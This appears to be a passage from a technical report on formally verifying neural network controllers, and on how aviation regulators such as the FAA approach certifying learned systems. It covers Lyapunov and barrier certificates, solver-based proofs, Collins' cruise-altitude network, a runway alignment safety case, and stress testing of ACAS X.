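A barrier function proves that a system stays out of trouble without proving that it settles anywhere. It is a formula h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For docking, h could be the speed limit at the current distance minus the actual speed. The condition, for a system that moves continuously, is

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

for some positive number α. While h is large it may fall quickly, but at the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. (Engineers also use barrier functions as live filters on a controller's actions, which a later section covers.)

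Suppose a disturbance shifts the small system's state by up to 0.1 in either direction at each step. The state may never settle at zero, but if it starts between −2 and 2, it stays in that range, because the worst next state from x = 2 is 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.

A system is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, or at a fixed exponential rate in continuous time. Contraction suits a drone that has to follow a moving path, because the path counts as one of the two trajectories.

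In the small system, whether gaps shrink depends on how distance is measured. Starting points of 2 and 2.2 both lead to zero eventually, but after one step they have become 1.9 and 2.14, so the gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.24. In ordinary distance, then, the system is not contracting near the edge. Weighting distance by 1/(2.5 − |x|)² makes gaps near the edge count for more. Measured this way, the same gap shrinks from 1.33 to 1.11, and every step shrinks every gap by at least a sixth. Such a rule for measuring distance is called a metric, and for larger systems researchers train a network to supply it.

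### Fitting the question into a box

Neural network solvers can check these conditions almost directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on doing this with α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 solver competition. The solver accepts any formula built from standard operations, including sines and products, so an engineer can combine the physics, the controller and V into one formula. The solver then checks this formula much as described in the previous section, except that it splits the box of states instead of individual neurons.

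The difficulty is that V must fall inside a region that is rarely a box. Li and colleagues get around this with an "or". For every state x in the box, they require that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else x_next is in the box and V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

Here ρ sets the size of the region and κ is the fraction by which V must fall at each step. If the condition holds, a trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ can never leave that region, because each step takes it to another state in the box with a lower V. It also approaches the target, because V keeps shrinking by a fixed fraction.

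For the small system on the box from −3 to 3, a check that V falls everywhere fails, for instance at x = 3, although the controller works for smaller states. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 3.9, the first clause exempts all states beyond about 1.97, and the condition holds for the rest. Because the condition requires a 10% fall, the proof stops near 2, while the true edge is 2.5. Requiring only a 1% fall would extend the proof to about 2.44.

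In continuous time, V must fall at a rate of at least κV. The engineer must also check that the motion never points out of the box at any point on its sides where V is below the threshold that defines the certified region.

V and its change are both zero at the target, so bounds with any slack cannot settle their signs near it, and the usual remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood. The theorem then shows only that every trajectory enters the neighbourhood and stays there, which is enough for most purposes. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, cover this neighbourhood with a separate argument based on a linear approximation near the target. That argument uses a constant that measures how sharply the equations curve, which they estimate by taking the largest value at many sampled points. A sample can miss the true maximum, so this part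 of the proof relies on testing.

When its time runs out, the solver returns "unknown", and an applicant who gets that answer has learned very little about the controller.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

Someone still has to supply V. For a pendulum with a network at the controls, x² will rarely be the best choice, so researchers train a second network as the certificate alongside the controller:

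1. Train both networks on sample states, with a penalty wherever V fails to fall.
2. Search for states that violate the condition, for example by following the gradient towards ever worse violations.
3. Add those states to the training data and repeat until the search finds nothing.
4. Give both networks to a solver. If it finds a violation, add that too and go back to training.

Suppose the small controller comes out of training with a weight of 3 for negative states, like the faulty network in the first section, but with its action still limited to 0.5. Sampling only positive states would never reveal the fault. A search over negative states finds x = −0.1, where the action is 0.3 and the next state is 0.18, so V more than triples. Retraining on that point lowers the weight, and once the weight is below 2.2, no violation remains between −2.5 and 2.5.

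Random samples can miss violations, which may fill only a thin slice of the state space. Hu and colleagues use several kinds of search to find them: one follows gradients, one trains a network to generate states that violate the conditions, and one moves a swarm of points using their combined results. Li and colleagues report that this training loop often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They instead include the solver's bounds in the training penalty, so that training improves the quantity the proof depends on. In their one reported comparison, on a two-dimensional quadrotor, this made verification five times faster.

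This arrangement should appeal to a regulator, who does not need to trust the training because anyone with a solver can check V, regardless of how it was found.

### Seventy-eight times larger than what?

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) certified a region 78 times larger than an older method could for a simulated pendulum, a 0.15 kg mass on a half-metre rod. The motor is just strong enough to hold the rod horizontal, and a disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's limit acts on the pendulum. The controller is a network with eight ReLU neurons and two memory values, which bring the closed loop to four states.

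Their certificate lets V rise a little when something disturbs the pendulum:

V(x_next) − V(x) ≤ γ²d² − e²,

where d is the disturbance and e² is the sum of the squares of the angle and the angular speed. Added up over time, this limits the total deviation that a given disturbance can cause. With their value of γ = 100 the limit is very loose. A steady disturbance at its maximum of 0.075 could cause a typical deviation of 7.5, and a full turn is only about 6.3 radians. The other half of the certificate, that the pendulum never leaves the region, is much more useful.

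The older method replaces each curved part of the system, such as the sine in the gravity term, with straight lines that enclose it. Proving stability then means solving a linear matrix inequality, which standard software does in seconds. But the proof must hold for every function between the lines, so the region it covers is small. In a second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues removed the disturbance and let the motor's output differ from its command by up to 25%.

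| Method | Area with disturbance | Minutes | Area with 25% motor error | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality, original controller | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, newly trained V | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, newly trained controller and V | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

(The areas are in radians times radians per second.)

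These are good results, but the 78-fold gain is mainly due to the baseline's conservative estimate of the stable region. For the same controller and the same V, α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times larger because it works with the sine and the motor limit directly. Training then added a factor of about 1.5. With motor error, the total gain is about 10-fold.

### Would a good search do instead?

The usual argument for requiring proofs is that testing cannot cover every state. This matters only if the controller fails in some of the untested states, as it does in an example from *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025).

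One study examined a rover that drives in the dark at one metre per second, among obstacles, while its estimate of its position gets steadily worse. The study simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, with random estimation errors, and recorded which states ever led to a collision. The simulations missed many unsafe states. More runs would not have helped much, because the results had settled within the first 1,000. Presumably a collision often needs a long series of errors in the same harmful direction, and random draws almost never produce one.

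Lin and colleagues' own method assumes the worst errors. For each state, it computes how close the rover could come to an obstacle within a time limit, working backwards from the end, and marks the state unsafe if that distance is zero or less. This is a form of reachability analysis. Many reachability tools enclose the possible states in a simple shape at every step, and the extra space in those shapes accumulates. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide to contain it. In a test with one obstacle, NNV 2.0, a popular tool of this kind, marked an unsafe region 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times as large after two and a half seconds. Lin and colleagues avoid this excess by solving on a grid, but their guarantee depends on the grid being fine enough.

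Random testing is therefore a poor substitute for proof, but a directed search comes much closer. On the pendulum, Junnarkar and colleagues found that a gradient search turned up no violations in a region of area 13.1, compared with 12.5 for the proved region. Before training, both areas were 8.2. The extra half-hour of computing was still useful, mostly because nobody knew the search was that good until the proof confirmed it, and because a regulator who is told only that a search found nothing can't tell whether the search was thorough. I don't think this settles the matter for every machine, but it is a better argument for proof than the fact that there are infinitely many states.

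### A robot that left its region

Detailleur and colleagues wanted to run a controller that plans 30 steps ahead on the balancing robot, but the robot's small computer couldn't run it fast enough, so they instead trained a network on about 2.3 million of the controller's decisions. The network has layers of 18, 12 and 6 ReLU neurons, plus two more layers that impose the voltage limit much as the clip function above does.

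The proof uses sums of squares. An expression such as x² − 2x + 2 is never negative, because it equals (x − 1)² + 1, and software can search for ways to write much longer expressions as sums of squares. The method suits ReLU networks because y = max(0, z) is equivalent to three polynomial conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The software found a Lyapunov function, with too many terms to print, and a region of attraction in the robot's four states (position, speed, tilt and tilt rate).

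The proof uses a linear model with parameters that the researchers measured, and it ignores the play in the robot's gears. They compared the network with a standard linear controller in five runs of each task. When the robot had to stand still, its typical position error was 1.7 cm with the network and 2.8 cm with the linear controller, but its tilt rate varied nearly twice as much with the network.

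When the robot had to move, its tilt error under the network peaked at 0.326 radians, or about 19 degrees. The published parameters imply that the certified region extends to at most 0.27 radians of tilt. Every run started inside that region, and according to the theorem the model can never leave it. The robot left it and recovered, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the model differs slightly from the robot. Detailleur and colleagues say gear play is part of the reason the network exceeded its design limits, and it is also a likely cause of the robot leaving the certified region.

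Model error matters most near the edge of the region. In the small system, the edge is at 0.5/(a − 1), where a is the growth factor. If the true factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the edge moves from 2.5 to 2. The proof covered a start at 2.4, but the state now goes from there to 2.5, then 2.625, and keeps growing. Without the actuator limit, the controller in the first section kept the system stable for any factor between 0 and 2.

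One remedy is to prove the property for a whole set of models. A proof for all growth factors from 1 to 1.25 would certify the range between −2 and 2 and still hold in this case. The pendulum experiment with 25% motor error takes this approach, and it covers errors that change from moment to moment. Li and colleagues give a similar rule for disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in a step, and V otherwise falls by the fraction κ, the state stays in the region as long as ν is at most κρ.

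Another option is to learn the model from data and account for measurement error in the proof. Hu and colleagues assume that the motion is a sum of known functions with unknown coefficients, and they require V to fall for every set of coefficients that fits the data. Suppose an engineer starts the small system at 1, takes no action, and measures a next state of 1.2 with an error of at most 0.02. The growth factor is then between 1.18 and 1.22, and the certified range ends at 2.27. Starting at 2 with the same measurement error would halve the uncertainty in the growth factor and extend the range to 2.38.

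Both replies work only for errors that someone has allowed for. Gear play, for example, would have to fit inside the margin or appear in the list of known functions, and an engineer who has forgotten about it probably won't have sized the margin for it or added it to the list.

### Faults and cameras

None of these proofs covers a broken sensor, but the region of attraction still gives a deadline for responding to one. If the small system's sensor sticks at zero when the state is 0.5, the state reaches 2.15 at step 8 and 2.58 at step 9. A second sensor must take over by step 8, because after that no controller can bring the state back and the only option is to shut the process down. An operator could use this deadline directly. It comes from the physics, whereas the deadline in the first section's failure entry came from a written requirement.

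Controllers that rely on cameras are harder to verify because nobody has an equation for what a runway looks like to the camera. Lin and colleagues studied a taxiing aircraft in which a neural network uses pictures taken at the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. They replaced the camera and network with an assumption that each estimate is wrong by at most a fixed amount, which they set from the errors on simulated runway images. The rest of the system has three state variables, and each calculation took at most two seconds.

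With bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, the aircraft would provably stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe. About one observed error in 300 therefore falls outside the guarantee, and a camera takes many pictures in 20 seconds. A single bad estimate would probably do little harm, since the analysis assumes the worst error at every moment. But the images came from a simulator, and fog or a wet runway at night could make large errors common.

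The method also identifies ways the controller can fail. If the controller reacts too strongly to sideways error, the aircraft overcorrects when the camera misjudges its position. If it reacts too strongly to heading, the aircraft can drift off the runway while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline. These findings are nearly complete entries for a failure analysis, since they give a cause and an effect, but they lack a likelihood and a means of detection. For the rover, Lin and colleagues used the analysis to set a limit on how long it can safely drive before it must switch on its headlights.

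### Ten dimensions

The number of states limits all of this work.

| System | States | Controller network | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | 3 | Simple formula; error bound in place of the vision network | At most 2 seconds |
| Rover in the dark (Lin and colleagues) | 3, plus time | Size not stated | About 30 minutes for network bounds, 20 seconds to solve |
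| Rover with one obstacle (Lin and colleagues) | 3 | 2 layers of 128 neurons | About 27 seconds |
| Pendulum with disturbance (Junnarkar and colleagues) | 4 | 8 neurons | 32 minutes, including training |
| Balancing robot (Detailleur and colleagues) | 4 | 36 neurons, plus 2 for the voltage limit | Not stated |

A grid with 100 points per state variable has a million points for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten, which is too many for any computer to check. Splitting the state space into boxes can lead to the same growth.

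In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a metric together for a simulated quadrotor with ten states. Each was a network with two layers of 32 neurons. They proved that the closed loop is contracting over a region 20 metres wide in each direction, with tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Training and proof took 644 seconds on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

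Contraction depends on a ten-by-ten matrix that changes with the state. Harapanahalli and colleagues compute a range for each of its 100 entries and must then check the worst combination. Trying every combination of extremes would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 10³⁰. A theorem from the 1990s reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. The number still doubles with each added state, so a system with 20 states would need about a million checks for every piece of the region.

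The result does not show that the drone stays inside the region, and it sets no limit on the control inputs, although that limit determined the outcome in the small system. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both for future work. In their simulations, some runs left the region, then returned and settled on the path.

The guarantee for following a path applies only if the drone starts close enough to the path that it cannot leave the region on the way. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple formula for this distance. For a drone hovering level in the middle of the region, the formula allows a starting error of about 0.056, or less than 6 centimetres if the whole error is in position. The true range is probably larger, but finding it would require searching for shortest paths in a curved ten-dimensional space, which their method otherwise avoids.

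## A cruise-altitude network and the US aviation regulator

The proofs about pendulums and quadrotors come from research projects, but Collins Aerospace, the avionics maker that worked with EASA on formal methods, has taken a small neural network into the FAA's approval process. The network recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot and has no connection to the flight controls. The case therefore shows how the FAA treats an advisory network, but is weaker evidence about learned controllers that act on an aircraft directly.

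### An agreement about one function

The altitude at which an airliner burns the least fuel changes as the aircraft gets lighter. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude, but doing so is demanding for an aircraft's computer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network instead, much as the ACAS Xu networks replace a large table.

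*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said at a conference panel that the function offered no new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. Collins and the FAA rated the function level D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides. A bad recommendation would mostly waste fuel or the crew's time on a request to air traffic control. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, which avoids one of the obstacles described in the first section.

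The FAA handled the network through an issue paper, a document in which the regulator and an applicant record a question that existing guidance doesn't settle and agree on how the applicant will show compliance. Collins began with a white paper that covered

- the network's architecture, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices;
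- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements on the function.

Ford said the work with the FAA took over a year. The approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, sets out a means of compliance for the network version of the function. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment, so Collins could use the same approach in more than one product. The FAA required the network to meet level D in full, even though it was a small component of a larger piece of software.

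Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that the project shows networks can be certified under existing processes. This slightly overstates the evidence, because an issue paper settles how an applicant may show compliance. The equipment must still comply and win its own approval. It is unclear whether any equipment with this network has done so. In their 2025 accounts, Collins engineers mention the agreement but no certified product.

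### Proving an error bound cell by cell

Test results show how far a network's output is from the right answer on the inputs that someone tried. The error on other inputs is called generalisation error, and engineers usually estimate it statistically. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method that Collins developed to prove a limit on it instead. The method suits networks that approximate a known function of a few bounded inputs:

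1. Divide the range of inputs into cells.
2. For each cell, write the property that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point in the cell.
3. Give each property to a solver, which encloses the network's possible outputs much as in the ACAS Xu proofs.
4. Where the proof fails, obtain new reference data, divide the cell further and try again. Heuristics choose the divisions so that few new data are needed.

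To complete the second step, the engineer needs both a finite set of reference values and a limit on how much the right answer can change between them. In the following example, that limit comes from knowing that the right answer never falls as the input rises.

Let the slow algorithm compute x² for x between 0 and 1, and let the network be

N(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5).

The network N matches x² exactly at 0, 0.5 and 1 and is too high in between, by at most 0.0625. The engineer doesn't know this and wants to prove the error is always below 0.2. N and x² both rise with x, so in a cell from a to b the error is at most the larger of N(b) − a² and b² − N(a).

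For the whole range, this gives a useless bound of 1. Cutting the range in half gives 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper half, so both fail. The lower half passes after one more cut, with bounds of 0.125 and 0.1875. The upper half is steeper and needs more cuts. The process ends with nine cells, the widest a quarter of the range and the narrowest a sixteenth, and uses 10 values from the slow algorithm. An even grid of sixteenths would have used 17.

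The proved limit of 0.2 is about three times the true worst error, and smaller cells would bring it closer. A limit of 0.05 could not be proved with any number of cells, because the network's actual error exceeds it. The engineer would discover this by computing the reference value at 0.25, where the network outputs 0.125 and the right answer is 0.0625. A proof may fail because a cell is too coarse or because the network is wrong, so the method generates new data as well as new cells.

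A bound of this kind would be valuable for cruise altitudes, but rounding can make the error on the pilot's display larger than the bound. Suppose that aircraft flying in one direction may use 35,000 or 37,000 feet, and that the system rounds its answer to the nearer of the two. If the slow algorithm gives 35,900 feet and the network gives 36,100, the 200-foot error becomes a 2,000-foot difference on the display. This probably does little harm, because flights at two levels about equally far from the optimum should use about the same amount of fuel.

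Clavière reports that Collins verified a network-based avionics function this way, but does not identify it as the cruise-altitude network. That network fits the method's requirements well, though there is no sign that the FAA's agreement depended on such a proof.

### Why the method stops short of images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as fast as the grids in the previous section. Dividing each of five inputs into 16 intervals produces about a million cells. Adaptive cells reduce the number, but it still grows exponentially. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) divides the possible starting states of an encounter between two aircraft into 198,764 boxes, even with both speeds fixed. Each box is a separate verification problem, although computers can work on many at once.

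A tiny image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs. Dividing each pixel's range into dark and light gives 2¹²⁸ cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers can't cover the whole input range cell by cell, but they can prove some properties of image networks, such as that small changes to one particular picture don't affect the output.

Even a faster computer couldn't check an image network's output for every possible input. An algorithm can supply the right answer for any valid input to the cruise-altitude network, but nobody has such an algorithm for images. Most patterns of 128 pixels aren't pictures of a runway or anything else, so they have no right answer to compare with.

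Collins had met the scaling problem before, in a 2023 study with EASA. *IPC Project ForMuLA* examined a deep network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so this network is even further from the controls than the cruise-altitude one. The engineers used formal and statistical methods to check the quality of the data, the network's stability and robustness, and its intended behaviour. One intended behaviour might be that the estimate never rises as the bearing's vibration gets worse.

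EASA concluded that such checks could support several of its certification objectives, but that the tools would have to scale better to handle models with many inputs. Solvers have improved since then, as the 2026 competition results on Collins's component-life networks show. But those results still cover only selected properties, and checking these is much less demanding than bounding the error everywhere.

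### What the FAA wants to know about a finished network

The FAA's 2024 roadmap explains why the agency was willing to start with one modest function. The agency thinks a single standard of evidence for all AI applications may be unworkable at this stage, so it wants companies to bring real projects, starting with low-risk ones, and wants to base general guidance on them. The roadmap identifies three kinds of network for early study: those that replace a slow calculation, those that recognise features of an image, and those that perceive the aircraft's surroundings. The cruise-altitude function is a clear example of the first.

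Risk depends on the aircraft as well as the function. The roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. A learned controller that flies the aircraft may therefore be approved for small drones long before it is approved for airliners.

All of this applies only to what the FAA calls learned systems, which stay fixed in service. Each retrained version needs its own assurance, which limits how often a company can release one. According to the roadmap, agreed methods for highly critical learned systems are three to five years away if the research goes well, and systems that learn in service are a lower priority.

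Another principle in the roadmap is to "treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human", because calling AI a copilot obscures who is responsible when it fails. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems* (Pham, 2025), an FAA presentation that lists cruise-altitude advice among its examples, divides that responsibility among four groups. Those who write the training software are responsible for the learning process, those who train the model for its behaviour, those who implement it for the software on board, and the applicant for the safety of the aircraft.

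FAA staff also want requirements on the six characteristics listed in the first section. The table gives the definitions from Bezzecchi and colleagues and applies them to the small network for x², supposing its training data were just the points 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Characteristic | What it measures | The small network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Perfect |
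| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Close to x² up to 1; at an input of 2 it outputs 2.5, where x² is 4 |
| Expected error | Error in use, measured statistically | About 0.04 on average, if all inputs are equally likely |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | After 300 random tests within a limit, 95% confidence that at most 1% of inputs exceed it |
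| Sensitivity | Change in output for a small change in input | 0.5 times the change below the midpoint, 1.5 times above it |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Poor, with nothing between the three points |

The small network has perfect precision but still makes errors almost everywhere, which is a good reason to ask for more than one metric. However, the list is weighted towards statistics, so an applicant could report an average error and a confidence level and leave the worst error unknown. A proved bound would give an upper limit on that error. For an advisory function at level D, the statistics are probably enough.

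### Judging a feature by what it does

Ford argued on the panel that engineers should verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety", however they implement it. He said pilots don't care whether a function is a neural network or ordinary software, as long as it works and alerts them when it fails. The rating of the cruise-altitude function follows this logic, because Collins and the FAA looked at what a bad recommendation could do to a flight, which would have been the same for a conventional program.

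This seems right as a way to set the assurance level. It is less convincing as an account of the evidence needed to meet that level, because how much anyone can infer from a test depends on the implementation. Ford stressed that a frozen network is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. The first section's faulty network is also deterministic, and it passes a test at 0.5 even though it pushes three times too hard for every negative measurement. The alert that pilots want is also harder to provide than it sounds, because the network's computer detects no fault when the network recommends a poor altitude, so something else has to detect the problem.

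Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, said on the same panel that he wants hardware and software around each learned module to detect a fault, alert the pilot and return the aircraft to a safe mode. Joby's autonomy software uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and classical methods for everything else.

Other companies avoid having to certify AI. Reliable Robotics, which is automating a Cessna Caravan from gate to gate, writes its flight software with classical algorithms. In Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations*, the company's Brandon Suarez calls AI that needs certification "basically a non-starter" for a startup, because there are no rules or standards to follow.

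The FAA had planned to fill some of this gap by now. Its roadmap scheduled a draft policy memo on machine learning in airborne equipment for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. In late September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts. The agency may have issued something that wasn't open for comment on that date, but Suarez's complaint is understandable.

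### Arguing for a network that steers on the runway

Occasional errors are tolerable in a cruise-altitude network, but not in the hypothetical system described in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026). That system keeps an aircraft's nose pointed along the runway centreline after touchdown, perhaps because the pilot is incapacitated. Paul, Prince and colleagues assume design assurance level A for it. The study, written mainly by GE engineers for the FAA, is research and does not represent FAA policy.

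Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate perception unit. In each unit, a filter rejects images unlike those in the training data, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to that line. The flight management system combines the three estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues build their case on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are exploring as an alternative to standards such as DO-178C. A product must have all three:

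- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Correctness and innocuity closely match the two claims that AVSI drew from conventional software assurance, that a program does what its requirements call for and nothing else. Intent concerns the requirements themselves. The study's sample requirements call for the angle between the aircraft and the centreline but omit the sideways distance, so an aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline and ten metres to its left would satisfy them. These requirements are only examples, but a review for intent ought to catch an omission like this.

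Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show, because nobody can tell which parts of a network the requirements don't need. Paul and colleagues therefore propose that engineers identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and then prevent or contain each one with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. If engineers do this for every failure condition, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. However, Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete.

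| Where | Failure condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Steering lost or incorrect | Aircraft can't complete a safe landing |
| Perception units together | No correction data, or dangerously misleading data | Flight management system has no path to follow, or follows a wrong one |
| One network: robustness failure | Noise, tilt or distortion that the training data lacked | Wrong distance or heading |
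| One network: unfamiliar input | A change in the data, for example after a sensor update | Filter rejects the image and the network produces no output |

Paul and colleagues also count an ordinary mistake as a failure condition. A network may give a wrong answer for a clear, normal image that wasn't in its training data, even though no component has broken. The unit can't detect this mistake itself, so the study requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

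That check works only if the units make different mistakes. The three cameras have different views, which helps, but they operate in the same light and weather. The study examines an existing network trained on 179,327 simulator images, shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Its test error is four to six times as high at night as in morning, afternoon or overcast conditions. Three units that all perform badly in the dark could agree on a wrong answer. All the images also came from a camera on the right wing, so this network provides little evidence about the nose and left-wing units.

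The alarm also needs a deadline. Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 40 metres per second with its heading wrong by two degrees. If the system runs ten cycles a second, the aircraft drifts 1.4 metres sideways before the alarm. At one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator took the training images, it drifts 14 metres. In one of the study's two scenarios, no human supervises or can override the autopilot, so an alarm alone would not save the landing. The requirement doesn't specify what would steer the aircraft after the alarm.

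These entries give causes, effects and one means of detection, but no likelihoods. Paul and colleagues leave open how to assign a failure probability to a network, as engineers do for a sensor. Engineers don't need one for conventional software, but a perception network makes some errors even when its developers have done everything right, so at level A somebody will need to know how often those errors occur.

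## Searching a collision avoidance system for its likeliest failures

The failure entries in the runway study had no likelihoods. One way to get them is to search a simulator for failures. Researchers did this with ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision alert system, while the FAA was still developing it. Their algorithm looks for the most probable way to reach a near collision. It produces a list of simulated accidents, and turning that list into documented failure behaviour takes considerable further work.

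ACAS X consults tables instead of a neural network, but the search uses only the system's inputs and outputs. It therefore also works on neural networks, including those too large for the solvers that check the neural version of ACAS Xu.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification is the search for any disturbance that makes the system fail, most-likely-failure analysis is the search for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails. Falsification alone is of limited use in traffic, because an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and finding that failure in simulation is not very informative.

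### Rewarding likely accidents

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turned the search into a game against the simulator. At each step the algorithm chooses the disturbances, which here are the pilots' manoeuvres when they are not following an advisory. It then collects a reward:

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s;
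- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the closest distance between the aircraft.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, the path with the highest total is the most probable one that ends in a near collision. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure.

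In the small system from the first section, the state follows x_next = 0.2x − b, where b is the measurement bias, and must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the state starts at zero and the bias is drawn afresh at each step from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. A bias of zero followed by a bias of 1 takes the state to −1, and the log terms add up to −12.5, apart from a constant that is the same for every two-step path. A bias of 0.192 followed by 0.962 also takes the state to −1, but its log terms add up to −12.0, which makes this path about 1.6 times as likely. Plain falsification would not favor the second path, because it doesn't take likelihood into account.

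The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that hides its internal state, so the algorithm could not rewind it to an earlier moment. Lee and colleagues got around this by letting the algorithm choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds from the start. It builds up a tree of seed sequences with a method called Monte Carlo tree search:

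1. From the start of the encounter, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward from that branch so far, N counts visits to the current point, n counts visits to the branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it. Now and then, also try a new seed at an old point.
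3. Finish the run with random seeds and update Q along the path.

The algorithm keeps the best run it has found. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated manoeuvres, so it cannot improve a promising one by adjusting it slightly and has to try new seeds.

### Eighteen near collisions in a hundred encounters

A statistical model based on national radar data supplied 100 starting situations that were likely to lead to a near collision. Both aircraft carried a prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which gives only vertical advice. The simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one, and the sensors had no noise. With 2,000 simulations per situation, the search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 situations. In another 100 situations, with three aircraft converging on one point, it found a near collision in 25. These figures measure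 how often the search succeeded, not how often accidents happen. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the same computing time found no near collisions.

Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand.

| Failure type | What happens | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing during the response delay | The aircraft cross in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot responds, so the pilot climbs towards the other aircraft | Often combined with turns that shorten the time available |
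| High turn and vertical rates | One aircraft turns sharply while the other descends fast | Very unlikely in operation |
| Manoeuvre against the advisory | The pilot flies the wrong way during the delay, then complies | Very rare, and ACAS X resolves most such cases |
| Sudden manoeuvre | A level aircraft accelerates towards another as they pass | Extremely rare; earlier alerts would help but would add unnecessary ones |
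| Three-way coordination conflict | Each aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two, and all three get the same climb rate | Very rare but important |
| Too little room | One aircraft is caught between two others | Perhaps no solution exists |

The coordination conflict is probably the most useful result because it is a design flaw that engineers can fix. The ACAS X and TCAS development teams already knew about it and were working on it. For several of the other failure types, Lee and colleagues argue that real pilots would fly this way less often than the model assumes, partly because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that pilots receive before an advisory. That is plausible, but it means that the ranking by likelihood depends on how accurate the pilot model is. The search also could not find any failure that requires a noisy sensor or a pilot who takes eight seconds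 to respond.

### ACAS X against TCAS

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic of the older system, TCAS, which extends both flight paths in straight lines, chooses whichever of a climb or descent gives more vertical separation, and issues the weakest advisory that gives enough separation. Engineers added many hand-written rules to this, and a small change to any of them can affect collision risk in ways that are hard to predict. ACAS X replaces these rules with optimised tables. Even if it is safer on average, it may do worse than TCAS in some encounters, and a regulator will want to know which ones.

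Lee and colleagues searched for these encounters by running two simulators side by side with the same seeds. They rewarded the search for finding a near collision in one and a wide separation in the other. They searched 2,700 starting situations in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

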